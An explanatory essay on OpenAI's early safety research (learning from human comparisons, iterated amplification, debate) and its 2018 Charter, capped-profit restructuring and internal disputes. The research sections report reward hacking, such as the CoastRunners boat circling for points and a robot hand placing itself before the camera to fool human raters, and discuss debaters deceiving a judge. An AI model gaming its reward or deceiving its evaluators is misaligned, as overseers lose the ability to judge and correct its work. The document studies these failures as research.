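Three papers from 2017 and 2018 give the fullest picture of what OpenAI's safety researchers worked on. All three deal with teaching an AI system what people want when nobody can write it down as a rule. The researchers tried having people compare clips of the system's behaviour, splitting hard questions into easier ones, and having two systems argue before a judge. The papers all came out after the March 2017 grant, but much of the thinking in them is older. Some of the ideas had already been written down in 2016, so the grant cannot have been their source.

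### Five problems and a boat race

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) set out much of the agenda nine months before the grant. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer, though Christiano did a small part of his work on the paper as a contractor there. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work.

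The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for using up cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
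- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its job in a factory uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking occur when a designer has written the wrong reward function. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when people would recognise good work but can't inspect all of it. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift are problems of machine learning reliability, and can cause accidents even when the reward function is right. Researchers had already studied both at length, especially safe exploration.

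Amodei and his co-authors avoided talk of superintelligence, which they thought could make discussions of accidents speculative and imprecise. They contrasted their experimental approach with the more philosophical work of MIRI. They also expected progress on scalable oversight to help ordinary reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error to earn reward), whether or not it improved safety. A company could therefore have found a practical use for work on any of the five problems. The list was still a commonly cited taxonomy in 2024, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. That paper tests three of the problems against real-world cases and concentrates on aspects that existing frameworks neglect.

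The paper's acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy and Greg Brockman of OpenAI for helpful discussions, and Ilya Sutskever for detailed feedback. Open Philanthropy's staff may have influenced the paper's list through those discussions, but that would have been before the grant to OpenAI.

In December 2016 Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark described a real case of reward hacking in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. It involved CoastRunners, a browser game on OpenAI's Universe platform in which players race boats but score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Its agent instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the course, yet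 it scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Designers add such rewards to make learning easier, but here the extra points changed the best strategy from finishing the race to going round in circles. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including human demonstrations and feedback. They thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough to stop the circling. They wrote this three months before the grant, and the safety team tested the idea in its next paper.

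### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reported the results in June 2017, three months after the grant. Christiano and Amodei wrote the paper with Tom Brown and with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the paper, OpenAI called the research "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team".

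The method is for tasks where people can recognise success but struggle to define it. Most people know a backflip when they see one, but few could write a formula that rewards a robot for doing one. Scoring everything the agent does would take a person too long, because it may need thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward predictor, to imitate a person's judgements and score the agent's behaviour. They asked people to compare behaviours rather than give numerical scores, because people found it easier to be consistent when comparing.

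Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The software selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare.
3. The reward predictor learns from the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then trains on its updated scores.

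The predictor gives every moment of a clip a score. If the scores for clip A add up to R(A) and those for clip B to R(B), the estimated probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Statisticians have used this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, since 1952. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one will beat the other.

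Suppose clip A shows a simulated robot turning over in the air, clip B shows it falling on its side, and each clip has only three moments. The predictor scores the moments in A at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 2.0, and those in B at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that a person will choose A is then P(A) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%.

The person's answer shows how good that estimate was. For each comparison, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

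loss = −[m(A) ln P(A) + m(B) ln P(B)]

If the person chooses A, m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0. If the person chooses B, the values swap, and for a tie both are ½. In the example, choosing A gives a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31, choosing B gives 1.31, and a tie gives 0.81. Training adjusts the predictor to lower the total loss over all comparisons. The unexpected choice of B would have about 2.7 times as strong an effect on the two clips' scores as the expected choice of A, in the opposite direction.

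People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. That assumption lowers the estimate in the example from 73% to 71%. It also caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, which limits the damage from a careless answer. The researchers trained several predictors on different samples of the data, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs for which their predictions varied most. This way of choosing questions was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

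### What a few hours of feedback could teach

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues used games and simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent and used it only to evaluate the results. In the Atari games, they also covered the on-screen score. For comparison, they trained some agents on the real reward and others on synthetic feedback, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher real reward.

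On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, perhaps because the reward predictor also learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before success. The researchers ran each task only once with human feedback, and one of them gave the feedback on two tasks, so small differences mean little.

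The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the agent came close to or matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but never matched ordinary training. The runs with human feedback used 5,500 comparisons per game and usually did as well as those with synthetic feedback or slightly worse. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the real score. An agent that moves at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

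Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Contractors gave most of the feedback after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for Atari, playing the game for five minutes. At the US minimum wage, five hours of their time would have cost about $36, and the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

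The method was most useful for behaviour that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for these tasks themselves, so the results do not show how well untrained people could teach new behaviour. DeepMind (2017) said that in some cases 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough.

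The learned reward could go wrong in the same way as the points in the boat race. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, the agent later behaved in ways they had not judged. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies. Continued feedback reduced this problem because people could rate the new behaviour poorly.

Continued feedback does not help if the person giving it is fooled. A simulated robot hand meant to pick up an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth, which they could do because they had spotted the trick. If nobody can tell a good result from a convincing fake, more comparisons will teach the predictor to reward the fake.

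The basic idea was already several years old. Researchers had published work on training agents from people's ratings and rankings since 2011, and in 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues had used much the same approach on simpler problems. The advance in 2017 was making it work with large neural networks and much more complicated behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had outlined the plan for these experiments in June 2016. It suggested training a model to predict rewards that people were too busy to give, and named Atari games as a test. That passage drew on an informal essay that one of the paper's authors had published on the blog where Christiano wrote about AI control.

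### Amplification

Christiano also had an early answer to the problem of tasks that people cannot judge. His slides *Scalable AI control* (January 2017) describe a loop in which an expert trains a weak AI agent. The two then work together for longer than either would alone, which should produce better decisions, and those decisions help to train a better agent. The slides date from two months before the grant and still give his affiliation as Berkeley.

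Christiano said he wanted an aligned version of "whatever AI systems actually work" at nearly the same cost, because otherwise, he argued, developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment. He listed as an unsolved problem whether a person working with an agent can do better than the agent alone without the pair's aims drifting. The whole loop depends on the assumption that they can.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei did not publish the full paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, until October 2018. They called the method iterated amplification. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A person's quick opinion might be poor, and the real results would not be known for about ten years. But the person could ask several copies of an AI model about smaller matters, such as construction costs, likely delays and which groups of passengers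 would lose out. The person would then weigh the answers, and the model would learn to give the combined answer directly. With the improved model answering the smaller questions, the person could reach a better answer still.

In the paper's notation, H is the person, X is the model, and Amplify(H, X) is the two working together. Training goes as follows:

1. H receives a question, puts a series of smaller questions to X, and combines the replies into an answer. The software records every step.
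2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, because a person's time is expensive.
3. H′ and X together answer a large number of new questions.
4. X learns to predict those answers in a single step, and the cycle continues with the better X.

At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H handle slightly harder questions, and so on. The process uses no outside measure of success. H's way of dividing up questions and weighing the answers determines the goal, so the method can only be as good as those choices.

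The researchers tested amplification on five small problems from computer science. A hand-written program took the place of the person.

| Task | How the program split the question | Times the program was called |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is repeated many times | Ask about half the repetitions, then the same number again from there | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, then ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
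| Find the label of the group to which a point belongs | Ask for a point closer to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the next point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all strings that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

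In the shuffling task, for example, the question might be where item 7 lands after 40 shuffles of 64 items. The program asks X where item 7 lands after 20 shuffles. If X answers 31, the program asks where item 31 lands after another 20, and X's reply is the final answer. X never sees the correct answer to the original question.

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model that trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Learning to split a question was far easier than learning to answer it. Amplification called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples.

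Errors could have built up from one level to the next. The shuffling questions had five levels of difficulty, each with about twice as many shuffles as the one before. If X got 99% of the easiest questions right and mistakes simply multiplied, it would get about 98% right at the next level and 85% at the hardest. The paper reports only a slight loss of accuracy at each step. But these tasks have exact answers and divide cleanly into parts, and a small misjudgement about a transport plan would be much harder to notice.

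Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that, because no person took part, their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They argued that people can, partly because human organisations often do better than any individual member. They added that copies of an AI model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no conflicting interests. That assumes the copies are already aligned, which is part of what the method is meant to achieve.

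### Debate

The third method, debate, was published in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, a user can ask one of the systems a question without holding a debate.

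Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for each place could fill a book, but the judge has to follow only one line of argument. If both sides are skilled, each will choose its strongest objection, so the judge can infer something about all the other lines from the result of that one.

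Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system proposes answers and the judge only checks them, the pair can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Learning from human comparisons is similar, since people judge behaviour that they could not produce themselves.

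An opponent extends the judge's reach. If Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and H is the judge's verdict on question q, Alice can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

There is some statement that she can defend against every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

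Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a lie. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. He challenges the second count. She splits it into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and he again challenges the second. She then says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to name either 15 or 16 as the prime. The judge checks that number, finds it isn't prime, and Alice loses. Exposing a false total for the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds, because each round halves the range.

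The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side might need an exponential number of steps to work out its case, which no real system could manage. They designed new forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

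### The handwritten-digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a neural network that could see only four or six pixels of each picture. The two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The table gives the share of pictures the judge identified correctly.

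| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate in which the liar could change its claim | Debate with both claims fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Fixing the claims in advance made a large difference because the liar had to defend one claim throughout. The test was otherwise hard on the honest debater, who had to beat all nine possible lies about a picture to count as the winner. Successful lies often passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest debater could not show that a stroke was missing.

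The experiment illustrates the idea fairly well but is weak evidence that it would work with people. Some of the improvement must come from having a well-informed player choose half the pixels, since the comparison used random pixels. The debaters chose each move with a search program that tried thousands of continuations against the judge, rather than learning to debate. The researchers also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers left proper experiments with human judges to later work.

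"AI safety via debate" devotes more space to possible failures than to results. Judges may favour whatever they already believe. Some good arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, so examining one piece is unlikely to settle them. Two debaters that had both become honest might forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying again and win. Training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous in itself. The researchers replied that ordinary reinforcement learning can already produce agents that fool their reward functions, whereas debate at least trains an opponent to point out the deception. That reply works only if the opponent is about equally capable and the judge can understand its objection.

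### Present uses and future systems

Learning from comparisons was immediately useful to any developer who wanted a robot or program to do something hard to define, and in 2017 it sometimes worked better than a reward function written by an expert. It also addressed an alignment problem, so it fit both strands that Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage.

In 2018, amplification and debate had much less to offer a developer interested only in its next product. Both methods were meant for tasks on which no person could supply or check the answers. When correct answers are available, training on them directly is simpler and more efficient, as the amplification experiments showed. Christiano and colleagues mentioned practical benefits, such as AI systems that could help with economic policy or manage the security of a large computer network, but the systems of the time were far from capable of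 this.

The dates separate the methods in a different way.

| Method | In writing before March 2017 | OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | Earlier research from 2011, a proposal in June 2016, and the boat-race post of December 2016 | June 2017, three months after the grant |
| Amplification | Christiano's slides of January 2017 | October 2018, 19 months after |
| Debate | Only a related suggestion in June 2016 | May 2018, 14 months after |

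*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made a suggestion related to debate, a reward function that would itself be an agent and look for cases where the main system's claims were wrong. Debate as a game before a judge seems to date from after the grant. Irving and colleagues wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", so it grew out of a project that Christiano had brought with him. They also thanked the Future of Humanity Institute for many useful discussions at a retreat in January 2018. Open Philanthropy had hoped to bring OpenAI closer to that institute, though Amodei and Christiano had already thanked one of its researchers, Toby Ord, in 2016.

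The grant therefore did not give rise to amplification or learning from comparisons. It could still have helped to pay for the staff and computers used to turn these ideas into experiments. Comparing OpenAI's research with that of other groups helps to test this possibility.

### What became of the methods

Learning from comparisons was the first of the three approaches to spread. In November 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a broader research plan around it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. One of the plan's two parts was learning a reward function from a user's feedback. That year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind also combined comparisons with human demonstrations on Atari games. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists their paper among the method's successors.

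OpenAI then moved the method from video games to language. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how people compared two summaries of the same text, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model trained on the reward model's scores. To get more reliable judgements, OpenAI hired a few contractors instead of using a large pool of online workers. Christiano, Amodei and Daniel Ziegler, the engineer who had joined the safety team in 2018, co-wrote the paper with others. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). OpenAI researchers later used the same method to train models to follow instructions.

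Amplification and debate remained proposals for longer than learning from human preferences did. Three years after the grant, Hubinger (2020) counted both among the "major contenders" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Nobody had yet shown that either could supervise a system more capable than its judges.

In 2025 and 2026, training on human comparisons was routine in making chatbots, while researchers were still working out how to supervise systems that people cannot check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate in arguing that a system is safe. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) develops the theory further, and the Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Other researchers train strong models on the imperfect answers of weaker ones. *EnsemW2S*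 (2025) reports significant gains from combining several weak supervisors, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) examines how to choose such supervisors.

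## The 2018 Charter and the move to a capped-profit company

Open Philanthropy hoped to improve OpenAI's governance as well as its safety research, and Karnofsky planned to push for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might cause. Within a year of the grant, OpenAI had a policy adviser and was drafting a public statement of its principles. Amodei hired the adviser and seems to have been more involved in the statement than Karnofsky was.

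### The countries plan

Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* identifies the adviser as Page Hedley. In autumn 2017, he proposed that OpenAI coordinate AI companies and governments to avoid an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. To Vima reports that this would eventually have led to something like an international regime for advanced AI.

Brockman's offshoot of the proposal, selling AGI to governments, became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". The New Yorker described it in detail in an April 2026 investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the reporters that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma. If China paid for OpenAI's technology and the United States did not, the United States might fall behind. Each government would therefore feel it had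 to pay, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody did. Clark said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Brockman's version would have made money from the competition between countries that Hedley's proposal was meant to reduce.

Accounts differ on how seriously OpenAI took the idea. To Vima reports only a brief discussion. The New Yorker, relying on several people involved and on documents from the time, reports that executives became more excited about the plan and discussed it with at least one potential donor. Brockman says he was not serious, which is hard to reconcile with discussing the plan with a potential donor.

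OpenAI abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. This is better evidence of staff influence than the coin sale a few months later, because someone who was there connects the employees' reaction to the decision. Neither To Vima nor thezvi mentions Karnofsky or the board helping to stop the plan.

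OpenAI's public policy work was more conventional. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", since they often mistrusted advice from companies. That April, Clark addressed a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on ethics, the effects of AI on work, and the need to measure and forecast AI progress (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). Will Hurd, the subcommittee's chairman, joined OpenAI's board three years later.

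### What OpenAI promised in the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter about a week before Clark testified. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. It made commitments under four headings, all of which affect safety:

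- Broadly distributed benefits: OpenAI would avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Its main fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in someone else's interests, was to humanity.
- Long-term safety: it would do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage other developers to adopt the results. In some circumstances it would also stop competing with a safer rival.
- Technical leadership: it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
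- Cooperative orientation: it would work with other research and policy institutions, but expected to publish less of its research in future.

The promise about rivals, often called the merge-and-assist clause, was the most unusual. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in separate agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

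This might help if two laboratories were both close to AGI and each needed six months for safety tests. Either could lose the race by stopping to run the tests, so both would have a reason to skip them. If the one slightly behind dropped out, the leader could take the six months, and the other's researchers could help.

The promise would be difficult to enforce. A rival with a 60% chance of building AGI within two years would meet the typical condition, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the rival was ahead, shared its values and took safety seriously. The Charter doesn't specify who would make these judgements or estimate the odds. OpenAI's leaders, who would have strong reasons to keep competing, could therefore conclude that no rival qualified.

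The promise also did not cover a careless rival like the one in Scott Alexander's essay on openness, so OpenAI would remain free to race against such a rival if one took the lead. Until then, OpenAI's commitment to technical leadership meant that it would help determine how fast the field advanced.

OpenAI said in the Charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It had already said before the grant that it might keep some technologies private. The Charter added a distinction between safety research, which should stay open, and other research, which might not. That distinction is hard to apply to a method such as learning from human preferences, which can make a system both easier to align and more capable.

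In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2's weights, the learned numbers needed to run the language model. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it had led OpenAI to the strategy of releasing systems in stages so that society could adapt.

### Who wrote the Charter

OpenAI did not say who wrote the Charter. It said the document reflected two years of work on its strategy and feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Amodei was evidently one of the main contributors. To Vima reports that he was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast despite having contributed less to it. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Amodei's more than 200 pages of notes from OpenAI show that he advocated the merge-and-assist clause. He wrote the notes before he led a rival company, but they still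 give his side of a dispute over credit.

Brockman had expressed similar ideas before the Charter appeared. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity", almost the same words as in the Charter. He also wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. The phrase was a Cold War slogan that living under communism was preferable to nuclear war. Amodei may have persuaded Brockman of this view, or they may have developed it together.

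Altman sent a draft of the Charter to Musk on 2 April, about six weeks after Musk had left the board, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" within an hour. The draft had the safety promises in almost exactly their final wording. The main change was to the definition of AGI, which referred to "creative work" in the draft and to work in general in the published Charter.

No public document connects Karnofsky or anyone else at Open Philanthropy to the text of the Charter. He probably saw it before publication, since he was one of perhaps four directors at the time and Altman had shown it to a former director. He could also have discussed it with Amodei, who was by then his brother-in-law. The Charter's promises on safety and racing fit Open Philanthropy's concerns, and its argument for technical leadership resembles Open Philanthropy's reason for joining a leading laboratory instead of funding only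 outside groups. But Amodei and Brockman held these views too, and nothing in the Charter can be explained only by Open Philanthropy's influence.

In September 2017 Karnofsky reportedly wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. Brockman's January email included a promise to "try our best to remain a non-profit", but OpenAI made no such promise in the Charter.

OpenAI wrote instead that it expected "to marshal substantial resources" and would minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. That wording allowed for investors. If Karnofsky commented on the draft, he either did not insist on nonprofit status or insisted without success.

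### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI wanted investors because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Fortune (2019) explained that its rivals inside large companies had an advantage because many of those companies owned cloud computing businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time.

Altman had been working on the new structure for about a year. In April 2018 he told Zilis he hoped to start raising money within four to six weeks, probably mostly from Reid Hoffman. In December he told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years of aggressive growth. The nonprofit had little in reserve, so he was presumably counting money promised to the new company.

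OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP on 11 March. In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share in the profits without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI said it had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit. In the published version, it said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

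OpenAI limited first-round investors to 100 times what they put in and expected lower limits in later rounds. If an investor put in an amount *I*, and the stake would have returned *V* without a cap, then

investor's return = the smaller of *V* and 100 × *I*

and the nonprofit received the rest. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would apply only after $1 billion in returns. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million of it, but if it earned $900 million, the investor would keep everything. Altman's idea in March 2018 had been a limit of 50 times, which would have given the nonprofit $400 million in the second case.

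OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as a safety measure as well as a way of sharing wealth. Shareholders who have reached their limit gain nothing more if the company takes a catastrophic risk for extra profit. But a limit of 100 times their investment is so high that investors would behave like ordinary shareholders until OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history.

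The other safeguards depended on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company:

- The company's main duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements that this came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake.
- Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the company at one time.
- Only directors without stakes could vote when the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.

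OpenAI also repeated its willingness to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even if investors received nothing. In 2022 Altman told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. Karnofsky's seat had become more powerful on paper, because the directors were now responsible for restraining a company with private investors. He was one of five directors who did not work for OpenAI. But his wife, Daniela Amodei, did, so his household may have acquired a financial interest in the company. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the rules treated a director's spouse.

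### Karnofsky's disputed vote

Karnofsky opposed part of the restructuring, according to The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi. He argued that OpenAI was severely undervaluing the nonprofit and said, "I can't do that in good faith". According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the official record lists him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining, and it supplied minutes that record an abstention.

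The minutes can't settle the dispute because their accuracy is what is disputed. The notes are useful evidence, but thezvi's excerpt does not identify who wrote them. In both versions, Karnofsky did not vote for the change. His reported objection is consistent with his earlier opposition to a for-profit company, which makes the general account more credible.

This is the most specific public evidence of Karnofsky using his board seat, and it concerns the value of a charity rather than which safety problems to work on. The nonprofit was contributing its staff and research to a company in which others would own stakes. The lower OpenAI valued that contribution, the larger the share of future profits it could give to investors and employees. Karnofsky's vote alone could not prevent this, but a recorded dissent might have led a regulator to look more closely, which seems to have been the lawyer's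 concern.

During closing arguments in Musk's lawsuit in 2026, OpenAI's attorney Sarah Eddy said the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's defenders can cite this figure, and private investment clearly made the nonprofit far richer than donations had. But Karnofsky's complaint was about the nonprofit's share, which could have been too small in 2019 even though the nonprofit later became very rich.

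### A new employer for the safety team

Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the new company, which had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy.

| | Under the nonprofit | Under OpenAI LP |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A charity | A company that the charity controlled |
| Pay | Salary and benefits | Pay that could include equity with a capped return |
| First obligation | A charitable purpose | The aims of the Charter |
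| Final authority | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, through its control of the company |

Safety was now one of the company's three main areas, which gave it more formal recognition than it had as one research group among several. OpenAI also said its day-to-day work would not change and that it would concentrate on new technology, not commercial products. The dangers it listed included machines that pursue goals their operators have specified badly, a problem that much of the safety team's existing research addressed.

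Equity could help the team hire, since OpenAI had been losing people over pay. But it would also give safety researchers a stake in the company's success, so those who argued for delaying a profitable system might be going against their own interests, even after signing an agreement that put the Charter first.

OpenAI did not announce a separate channel between the safety team and the board. Altman, the company's chief executive, was a director of the nonprofit, as were Brockman and Sutskever, so managers could speak for the staff at board meetings. Staff could still contact Karnofsky informally. Employees could evidently write to the board too, since Altman later accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send it negative feedback about him. The Amodeis denied this, and Altman told The New Yorker that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

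### Microsoft's veto

Amodei relied on his own bargaining power when OpenAI negotiated a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019. According to The New Yorker, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that put preserving the merge-and-assist clause first, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that allowed Microsoft to block any OpenAI merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

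According to Amodei, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get another colleague to confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this. The contract terms would be better evidence than either man's memory, but the reports do not reproduce them.

If Amodei described the provision accurately, OpenAI had given up part of its ability to keep the promise. Three months earlier it had said it would merge with a suitable rival even if investors received nothing, and now a large investor could block such a merger. OpenAI could still have helped a rival by sharing research or ending its own project, and the provision did not affect most of the Charter's other commitments. "Eighty per cent" therefore reflects how much Amodei valued the clause. The reports do not include Karnofsky's response to the provision, or whether he knew of it before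 the deal closed.

### The departures to Anthropic

Relations between OpenAI's leaders worsened in 2020. That March, Altman had the executives review one another's work, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. She rebutted the review point by point. Late in the year, as a group prepared to leave with Dario Amodei, Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. He had led the safety team and become a vice president, but he still did not think he had a reliable way to bypass OpenAI's management.

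He left with his sister and nearly a dozen others, and they founded Anthropic. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which would study AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. To Vima attributes the split to both safety concerns and disputes over power and credit. The two are hard to separate because the disputes were partly about who would direct the research.

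### The Charter in 2026

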